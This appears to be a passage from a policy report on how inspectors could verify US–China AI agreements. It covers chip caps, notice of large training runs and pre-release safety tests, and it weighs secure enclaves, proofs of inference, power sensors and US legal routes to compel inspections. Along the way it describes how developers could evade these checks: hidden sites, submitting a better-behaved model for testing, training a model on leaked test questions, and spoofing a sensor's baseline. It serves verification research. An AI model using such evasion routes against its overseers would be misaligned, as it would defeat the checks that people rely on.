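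These visits would take place at the data center operator's premises. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers or data center operators file confidential hardware reports, modeled on the itemized lists of material that nuclear plants prepare for the IAEA. She rates the idea as not very feasible at present, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Her reports would also list memory, networking and cooling equipment. A rival who saw these entries would learn how fast a company could train a model and what was slowing it down, so a treaty that only capped chips should leave them out.

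The obvious way to cheat is to build an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments could reliably find one, since AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They prefer to track new chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. That would miss the millions of chips already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. Governments have also lost sight of some chips through smuggling, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as large enough in scale to undermine American export controls. Inspectors could therefore check a cap fairly easily at a declared site but would struggle to verify it across a whole country.

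### Notice of large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong.

The threshold would be a number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice. The site would reach the threshold in about 29 days, using about 7 million chip-hours. It has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so a secret run would need only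 8 percent of them. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for the other 92 percent. If ten such sites shared the run, each would have to hide less than 1 percent of its yearly chip-hours.

Inspectors would therefore need detailed records of how the chips had been used. Cloud providers, which rent computers to other companies, already record chip-hours and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. In studies, software has also identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But the operators in those studies were cooperating, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

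A stronger check is to repeat part of a declared job and see whether the result matches. Inspectors' computers would need the developer's code, data and weights to do this. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is "a tall order".

Even without the code, these records would reveal far more than a count of chips would. Daley expects that a monitor would learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a developer organizes its training. The American law on chemical inspections protects research, but that protection would help an AI developer little because the training run being inspected is itself the research.

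A developer could also follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. A more efficient training method can produce the same model with less computing, and a finished model can become more capable if it uses more computing on each answer.

Some researchers would therefore start with a simpler rule, under which chips may run only approved, finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that limits on training are probably harder to check, but cautions against relying only on the simpler rule. Checks on training would allow some training to continue, which developers would presumably prefer to a complete halt.

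### Safety tests before release

A third possible promise is that no developer will release a model before completing an agreed set of safety tests. This is closest to what Washington and Beijing have discussed, since Bessent expected them to share testing methods. Inspectors would need evidence that the developer ran the tests properly and then released the same model it had tested. They would work mainly at the developer's offices or on servers it controls.

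Developers usually let outside evaluators query a model but not examine its weights, according to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). An inspector with only this access cannot tell which model is answering. Handing over the weights would solve that problem, but it would also give the inspector the model itself, as if a defense contractor had let a Soviet inspector take home a working missile.

The tests may need to be kept confidential too, because questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions beforehand can train its model to pass. Nuclear inspectors rarely have the second problem, because a plant's operator gains little from knowing how they will weigh the uranium.

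A company could cheat by submitting a better-behaved version for testing or by changing the model afterwards. It could also use a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it, which would not break the promise.

Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so a good result, even from an honest test, might not mean that a model is safe. Drug companies raised a similar objection to visits that could not prove a plant innocent. Negotiators could avoid some of this problem by asking inspectors to confirm only that the tests took place, but that would give the other government much less reassurance.

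### Why several companies would have to admit inspectors

Hercules ran the plant that Soviet inspectors watched, but an AI developer often trains its models in another company's data center. Amazon agreed to provide Nvidia servers to OpenAI for seven years, according to a headline in Wccftech's *Sovereign AI plays officially arrive*. Hosting chips for other firms is common enough that lawyers publish guides such as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* for the operators.

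A developer that rents its chips could agree to inspections but could not let inspectors into the owner's building. The owner could show inspectors the chips and the billing records, but might not know what the developer was training. If the records did not match, each company could refer the inspectors to the other. The building might also hold work for customers with no connection to the treaty, as Plant 19 in San Diego did.

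Google is a simpler case because it develops models and also runs a large cloud business. But inspectors who wanted to track its chips from the factory would still need access to the chip makers, some of them in countries outside the agreement. Daley points out that developers, cloud providers and chip makers have different secrets and incentives. A rule that satisfied one might therefore alarm another.

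### How far physical access can go

Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the technical tools they describe need years of research, but they remain hopeful because closer physical access can often make up for the missing tools. Their argument is convincing for counting chips but less so for training runs, because an inspector standing beside a machine cannot see what it is computing.

Their best answer is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data while training a model, but a finished model sends customers very little text by comparison. A data center could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This is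 closer to Magna's size rule than anything else proposed for AI, because it limits how much data can get through and doesn't reveal what the data is.

The slow cables would also prevent training that the treaty allowed, so they suit only sites set aside for inference. Engineers also keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which would force inspectors to tighten the limit.

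Physical access works best for checking the bluntest rule, which is to close data centers entirely. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that the technical tools for verification are not ready, so if states agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. The author disclaims any expertise, but the reasoning is sound, since it is much easier to confirm that a building is idle than to confirm what it is computing. Closing the data centers would also mean that the companies lost their paying customers as well as their research.

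Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments badly want an agreement, and compare the political will required with the American response to the September 11 attacks. Without that will, few companies or governments would accept so much access.

### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley disputes that better technology will let inspectors learn more while intruding less. He accepts that sensors and automated analysis can detect violations without anyone entering sensitive rooms, but the same analysis can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the developer's next model would be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data it hands over today.

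He expects this fear to reinforce itself. A worried state restricts what it shares, which raises more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which worries the first state more. A better sensor can therefore make the two sides disagree more.

Daley thinks engineering cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

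Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is for monitoring equipment to separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and for the inspected side to be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A tape measure at Magna met this standard almost perfectly, since it produced only a length and Hercules could watch the inspectors read it. The production records at Monsanto's plant in Luling revealed much more, and an engineer posing as an inspector used them and the equipment to work out much of the process.

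The dispute over the CargoScan X-ray machine at Votkinsk also fits Daley's account, because the Soviets objected partly to how the Americans stored its tapes. But the two governments settled the dispute within weeks, so the spiral he describes can be stopped. He argues that negotiators should plan for the spiral, not that it is inevitable. He also admits that nobody has shown that filterability works for AI against a determined state. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks.

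Harack is more optimistic. He argues that both sides can read every line of a computer program before it runs and make sure that it keeps nothing it does not need, which nobody can do with a human inspector's memory. This is a good response to the worry about what monitors might take home, but it does not address Daley's point that even permitted answers can reveal secrets when a rival collects enough of them.

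### Tests of secure enclaves

The most developed method for limiting disclosure is the secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. An evaluator and a developer can both check the fingerprint, send in their secret material, and receive only the result they agreed on.

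In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *AI Verification* describes the trial as using private data from several organizations, but *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset, so the trial tested the procedure but put neither organization's secrets at risk. With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes to agree on a test and run it. Nearly all of that time was spent on people reviewing and approving the code, while moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds.

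On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Its partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. One set of questions came from the reserve of a private safety benchmark, which no model had seen. AVERI, an American organization that evaluates AI systems, handled those questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

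The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several limitations of the test. Evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have been too much work. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The test used a single Nvidia chip, but the largest models would need many chips linked together.

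A foreign government would probably be harder to satisfy than AVERI. An enclave is secure only if the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip do not conspire. In this test, those companies were Google, Intel and Nvidia. All three are American, so the US government could pressure them, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to assume that they would refuse to go along.

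Harack accepts that current enclaves may be good enough to protect commercial secrets but not to withstand an attack by a great power. He suggests running the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center that both sides guard. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a request for ideas from industry and researchers, also lists better protection against side channels among the advances enclaves still need. A side channel is an unintended clue, such as the time a chip takes to finish a task, that can reveal what the chip is processing.

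### Proofs, sensors and modified chips

An enclave can show that a test took place, but customers might later receive a different model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer publish a fingerprint of its model and then prove mathematically that a particular reply came from that model, without revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Producing one takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing as ordinary use of the model.

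Inspectors could keep the extra computing below 10 percent by asking for proofs of only one reply in a thousand. But the proofs cover a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. When researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the words this version ranked highest, none matched completely, according to Ticong. A developer might therefore have to serve all its customers with the special version for spot checks to be of much use. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial products.

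A sensor outside the chip needs no access to the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. He built a monitor using only current readings from permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It detected all 188 periods of training he had hidden among ordinary inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

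The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. A worse problem arises if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and fail to flag it. Inspectors would need to control the recording, which would again require physical access. The method also suits a ban on training better than a threshold, because it was designed to detect prohibited training, not to measure the size of a declared run.

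Chips that counted their own operations would suit a threshold much better. Nvidia's H100 chip already has such counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because engineers designed them to find faults and the chip's internal software can access them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to add a separate security processor and seal it with the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

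Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into new chips would take longer, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, inspectors could not rely on these chips until the middle of 2032 at the earliest. The Soviet monitors reached Utah less than seven months after the INF Treaty was signed. On a similar timetable, AI inspectors would have little more than chip counts, company records and whatever the host was willing to show them.

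## Drafting an arrangement that would bind an AI developer

If the United States and China agreed on AI inspections soon, their inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip counts and company records. The US government would need a legal way to get both from AI developers, over which it has little leverage. Hercules depended on missile contracts, and nuclear companies need a federal license to operate. For now, AI developers don't depend on the government in either way.

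### What developers already agree to

AI developers let outsiders, including a foreign government, examine their models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. In September 2026 it reported on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI therefore let a foreign agency use a more dangerous version of the model than its customers would get.

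Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators would learn much more than visitors, and their position would be somewhat like that of the resident monitors at Magna. But they would be there at the company's invitation, and the company could ask them to leave.

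On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four promises from each company: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can apparently choose who audits it and how.

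None of these arrangements admits inspectors from a rival state. Britain is an ally, and the only other foreign agency known to have tested a company's secret model under similar terms is Singapore's, which took part in Google's enclave trial.

A company willing to host Chinese inspectors might also need an export license first. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and this could apply to a data center that let a Chinese engineer study its most advanced chips. Washington has been tightening these rules. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Any law on AI inspections would need to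 exempt from these rules whatever the treaty lets inspectors see.

Companies that tried to agree on inspections among themselves could instead run into antitrust law. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The risk is real, though a company might also use these lawsuits as an excuse to avoid inspections. Congress could remove the risk with a short exemption.

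### How much a defense contract is worth

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI tools for national security. OpenAI's chief financial officer later said that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion that year, so the award was worth at most about 1 percent of a year's revenue at that rate. The share is probably smaller now, because OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then.

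At Hercules's Magna operation, by contrast, 75 to 80 percent of the work involved missiles. If the Pentagon had told OpenAI to admit foreign inspectors or lose the award, OpenAI could have given up the money with little effect on its finances. It might still have worried about losing other government business or the goodwill of officials who regulate it. Those risks put real pressure on a company, but a government cannot rely on that pressure when it promises a rival country access.

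The 1998 ban on requiring contractors to waive constitutional rights covers only chemical weapons inspections, so the main legal limit on an inspection clause for AI developers would be the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which restricts the government's power to demand such waivers in exchange for a contract. Under the test that Stockton preferred, the clause would need a rational connection to the contract.

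An inspection clause in a Pentagon contract would be easiest to defend if it covered only the place where the developer worked on the Pentagon's project. But a treaty on large training runs would apply mainly to the developer's biggest commercial models, which it might train in another state, on chips owned by another company. A court might accept that the government has an interest in how a supplier trains a model the government is buying. It would be less likely to accept a clause that let inspectors into every data center the supplier used when the government had only bought a chatbot for one office.

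The clause would also not bind any developer without a defense contract, or any data center owner that had not signed a subcontract with the same terms.

Contracts would be more useful for preparation. The Pentagon paid a company to rehearse for treaty exhibitions at Vandenberg. The government could also pay AI developers to hold mock inspections, separate their records and build a room where inspectors could read the records. This would pay companies to cooperate without asking them to give up a right.

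### Is there a license to attach inspections to?

No federal law requires a company to hold a license to train or release an AI model. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system for the government to examine advanced models before release, but developers' participation is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring.

The proposal closest to a nuclear license comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need authorization from Congress to do business. A new federal authority would charter smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

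A charter would give the government the leverage over AI developers that it has over nuclear plants, since a company that blocked an inspection could lose its right to do business. But two details of the plan would make inspections harder. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so every developer would have to rent its chips and every inspection would involve at least two companies. The plan also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether the owner of a data center would need a charter. By late November, Jayapal had published only an outline and had not introduced a bill.

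States have gone further than Congress. Illinois requires safety audits, and California created a process for validating AI auditors in October, according to Crowell & Moring. A state can't admit a treaty's inspectors on the country's behalf, but its audits could produce records useful to them. A developer that already logs its large training runs for an Illinois auditor would find it easier to report them under a treaty, much as nuclear companies reused the accounts they kept for the NRC.

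Congress may override some of these laws before they have much effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new outside-audit obligations on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter rules.

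The European Union has more power over American developers than any American state does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access that includes source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

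For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or three times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon award. The threat of losing European customers would matter even more. American drug companies accepted British inspectors in return for access to the British market, and AI developers face a similar choice in Europe. But these articles cover access to models and documents, so they would not let a European official enter a data center in Texas. China could impose similar conditions only on American companies with Chinese sales to lose.

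The United States licenses the export of advanced chips, which may be its best existing means of getting AI developers to accept inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also hosts chemical weapons inspectors, could try to make an export license for a developer's overseas data center conditional on accepting inspections there. This would not cover data centers in the United States, which China would most want to inspect.

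### Adapting the chemical weapons law

Congress would therefore need to pass a statute to make inspections cover every large developer. The 1998 law on chemical inspections is the best model because it binds companies even if they have no government contract and need no license. The table covers the law's main provisions.

| Provision in the chemical law | Equivalent for AI | Where it breaks down |
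|---|---|---|
| Declaration: plants report chemicals above a set weight | Developers report training runs above a set number of operations, and data center owners report their chips | Neither company may know enough to file the whole report, and better training methods make the threshold out of date |
| Selection: the OPCW chooses plants by neutral criteria | A joint body visits every large site once a year or draws sites at random | With so few developers, inspectors would return to the same companies again and again |
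| Consent: the owner has four hours to agree | The developer and the data center owner both have to agree | One may agree while the other refuses, perhaps to protect other customers |
| Warrant: a judge approves one visit with a fixed end | The warrant names the rooms, chips and usage records | It does not suit resident monitors, and some records may be stored abroad |
| Excluded data: research and pricing, unless the treaty requires them | Model weights, source code and customers' data | A limit on training is a limit on research, so inspectors may need some of what the law excludes |
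| Liability: companies can claim for stolen secrets | The government pays for leaked weights or training methods | One claim could cost billions, and the source of a leak would be hard to prove |
| Security exception: the president can refuse any inspection | The president can exclude military and intelligence computing | The same chips can do secret and commercial work, so an exclusion could hide a banned training run |

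The problems with declarations and consent come mostly from rented chips. Congress could solve much of this by requiring reports from both the data center owner and the developer renting the chips. The owner would report how many chips it had and who rented them, and the developer would report what it used them for. Inspectors could then compare accounts from two companies with different interests, which would be an advantage over the chemical inspection system, where the company being checked writes most of the records.

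The warrant may be easier to get for AI than for chemicals. A judge has to be satisfied that officials did not pick a company arbitrarily, and a treaty could ensure this by requiring inspectors to visit every declared site each year. Visiting hundreds of chemical plants annually would be impractical, but there are far fewer places where a company can train its largest models.

The penalties would need to be much larger than the chemical law's maximum of $25,000 a day, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 40 seconds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced in July, is closer to the scale needed. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast.

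The security exception is the hardest provision to fix. If a president keeps inspectors out of one building at a chemical plant for security reasons, they can usually still check the rest of the site, but 10,000 excluded chips at a data center could train a model large enough to matter. China would probably ask for the same exception and use it to hide its own most worrying work. A treaty could limit how many chips each side may exclude, but inspectors would still need to count them from outside the room, perhaps by measuring the power it draws.

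### Could inspectors come without a warrant?

The warrant exception for closely regulated businesses would probably not cover an AI developer, since *Patel* kept the list of such businesses very short. The government could argue that advanced AI is more dangerous than junkyards, which are on the list, and cite developers' own statements as support. For example, Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model that threatened to soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

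Besides showing danger, the government would have to point to detailed rules that told AI companies to expect inspections, and the federal rules are still mostly voluntary. If Congress wrote such rules to create the exception, a court might reject the argument as circular. The exception would save the government a few days at most, so it makes little sense to base a treaty on it.

Anthropic's draft also supports using a court procedure. It would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a dangerous model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The draft requires regular reviews by outside evaluators who register with the department. A company has an interest in making it hard for the government to stop its products, so the draft should not settle the issue. Still, a developer that proposes court orders for shutdowns would find it difficult to object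 if inspectors also needed a warrant to enter.

Other bills are competing with it. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals, as reported, provides for foreign inspectors, but any of them could create the reporting duties and the office in Washington that an inspection law would need.

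Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties support safety rules for advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican will still be in the White House.

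### What a leaked model could cost

The chemical law lets a company claim compensation from the US government if an international inspector steals its secrets. The same promise would be much more expensive for AI. Lieu's bill is a rough guide to which systems are worth worrying about. It covers only those that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If a leak halved the sales of a system earning that minimum for a year, the company would lose $250 million in revenue.

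A large developer could lose far more. If a leak cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue a tenth of that amount, it would lose $2 billion. That is roughly twice the Congressional Budget Office's highest estimate of what START would cost the United States in a typical year, after adjusting for inflation. The $2 billion figure is only an illustration. A court would consider the value the company had lost rather than its revenue, and a model loses much of its value once a better one appears.

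Proving that a leak came from an inspection would be a bigger problem than the amount of compensation. Under the chemical law, if a company's technology appears elsewhere within a reasonable time after an inspection, a judge may treat that as evidence of a leak. But rival AI developers often release similar models within months of each other without stealing anything, and hackers or employees can also take a model. If Congress kept the chemical law's generous burden of proof, the government might pay for thefts unrelated to inspections, but a stricter test would leave companies with little confidence of ever being paid.

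Congress could cap claims under the statute. But if a court ruled that the leak was a taking of private property, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation regardless of the cap.

The simplest safeguard is to keep inspectors away from the weights. Inspectors who only count chips and read usage records can't steal the model. The records could still help a competitor, but they are worth far less than the weights. A liability clause copied from the chemical law would therefore work fairly well for a cap on chips or a notice of training runs, but it would be reckless for an inspection that required giving inspectors a copy of the model.

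### A draft treaty that cites these precedents

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

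Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared data center that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners who wanted to move chips would have to give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its permission.

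The draft cites the 1998 chemical weapons law to show that the United States can make private companies obey a treaty. The law is a fair precedent for declarations and short visits. But the draft also calls for continuous checks at every declared site, which may include resident inspectors, cameras and reruns of some of a company's computing jobs. The law gives little support for such checks, because it caps a routine visit to a typical chemical plant at 24 or 96 hours.

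For the continuous checks, Scher and colleagues point to American regulators. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. These examples show that a private business can function with officials on site every day, but those officials work for the American government, and the businesses can't legally operate without them. Magna is still the only American precedent for resident foreign inspectors at a contractor's plant.

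The draft also suggests that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, not counting the building or the lost business. The government wouldn't need to pay this for most large sites, because the draft lets owners keep their chips and stay where they are. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cedar Point*, it might still owe them something for the inspectors' constant presence.

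If the government acquired the data center through a taking, it could admit inspectors as the owner, as it probably could at Plant 19 in San Diego. The draft does not discuss this legal advantage. The developer would become a tenant or an operator, and its consent would matter much less. No company would welcome this, and few members of Congress would vote for it unless they were very frightened.

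A related treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers suspected cheating in an article titled *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*. A majority of the treaty's executive council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would host at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the inspected country and its accuser would have to approve the team.

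American courts would probably not allow this schedule if the owner refused the inspection. The government would have a day to show a judge evidence of a breach, while the chemical treaty allows 108 hours before inspectors must enter the site. Unlike the chemical treaty, the article makes no exception for a country's constitutional limits on searches, so an American judge who refused a warrant could put the United States in breach. The power to approve inspectors is a better idea, because it would reassure companies without delaying a visit.

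The article's protections for whistleblowers would be much easier to put into American law. They would void any part of an employment contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation. Hearing from an employee doesn't require entering a building, so the protections raise few Fourth Amendment problems. Anthropic's draft bill also protects whistleblowers, which suggests that developers might accept some version of these protections. Developers would object more strongly if employees could report directly to a foreign government, as the article allows.

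Scher and colleagues would restrict not only training but also research, including work on more efficient chips and methods. They compare these restrictions to nuclear weapons secrecy rules, which can cover ideas a private scientist develops alone, and they concede that it is unresolved whether those rules are constitutional. A company could admit all the treaty inspectors and still go to court over what its researchers may publish. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

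### Who should do the inspecting?

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students for two days to see what negotiators of AI agreements could learn from old treaties. They worked from a database of 99 verification provisions in treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the number of countries in a treaty largely predicts who inspects. In treaties between two countries, 58 of 61 provisions (95 percent) had the countries inspect each other. In treaties with more members, 53 percent of provisions did, and international organizations carried out the inspections under the rest. These organizations were responsible for about a fifth of all the provisions, but for 9 of the 13 that covered challenge inspections.

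The first result is not very surprising, since two countries that want to check on each other have little need for an organization. The second is based on only 13 provisions, and it counts what treaties allow rather than what inspectors did. For example, the chemical treaty assigns challenge inspections to the OPCW, but apparently none has ever taken place.

The researchers drew different lessons from the same database. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI labs, while preparing for an international inspectorate later. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari think bilateral arrangements will be insufficient and want a new organization modeled on the OPCW, partly because of the OPCW's experience with industry. The new organization would rely mainly on continuous monitoring,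 such as of power use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful country.

Companies would probably prefer the organization, because its staff would not answer to Beijing. But an automatic trigger would be a problem in an American court, because a judge would want to know how often the alarm was wrong before letting it justify a search. The current sensor that Kimpson tested raised a false alarm within nine hours. A treaty could instead use alarms to choose sites for routine visits, under rules that a judge could read in advance.

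Pay is a more practical difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Inspectors could therefore multiply their salaries by joining a company they had just inspected, and the company would learn exactly how the inspections worked. Inspectors might also be less strict with a company they hoped to join.

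The total cost would be manageable. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying 100 AI inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Lieu's bill would treat that same amount as the cost of training a single large model. It would be harder to persuade governments to pay an inspector several times what they pay their own ministers. Governments could hire contractors, as the United States did for Votkinsk, and bar them for a few years from working for any company they inspected.

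A third Uppsala study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, casts doubt on how deep the inspections would go. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, and the researchers think politics explains them better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict checks because each wanted to impose them on the other.

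The method can't support decimal precision, because the researchers chose how much weight to give each factor, and their online tool lets users change the weights. None of the six factors records who owned the sites, so the study can't show whether private ownership weakened any treaty. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reports and agreed triggers, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to get. The drug companies' resistance to inspections supports this expectation.

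### From signature to first visit: an example

Washington and Beijing were not negotiating any inspections of AI developers as of early December 2026. Both governments say the dialogue they set up in September is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the two still had to settle the details of their channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

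Trump and Xi's main new understanding on AI was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the source for this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents had another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

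Suppose they change their minds and sign an agreement on March 1, 2027. Each country promises to give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and to let a joint team of inspectors check its notices. A developer in California plans to train a model on 10,000 chips in Texas that it rents from a data center company.

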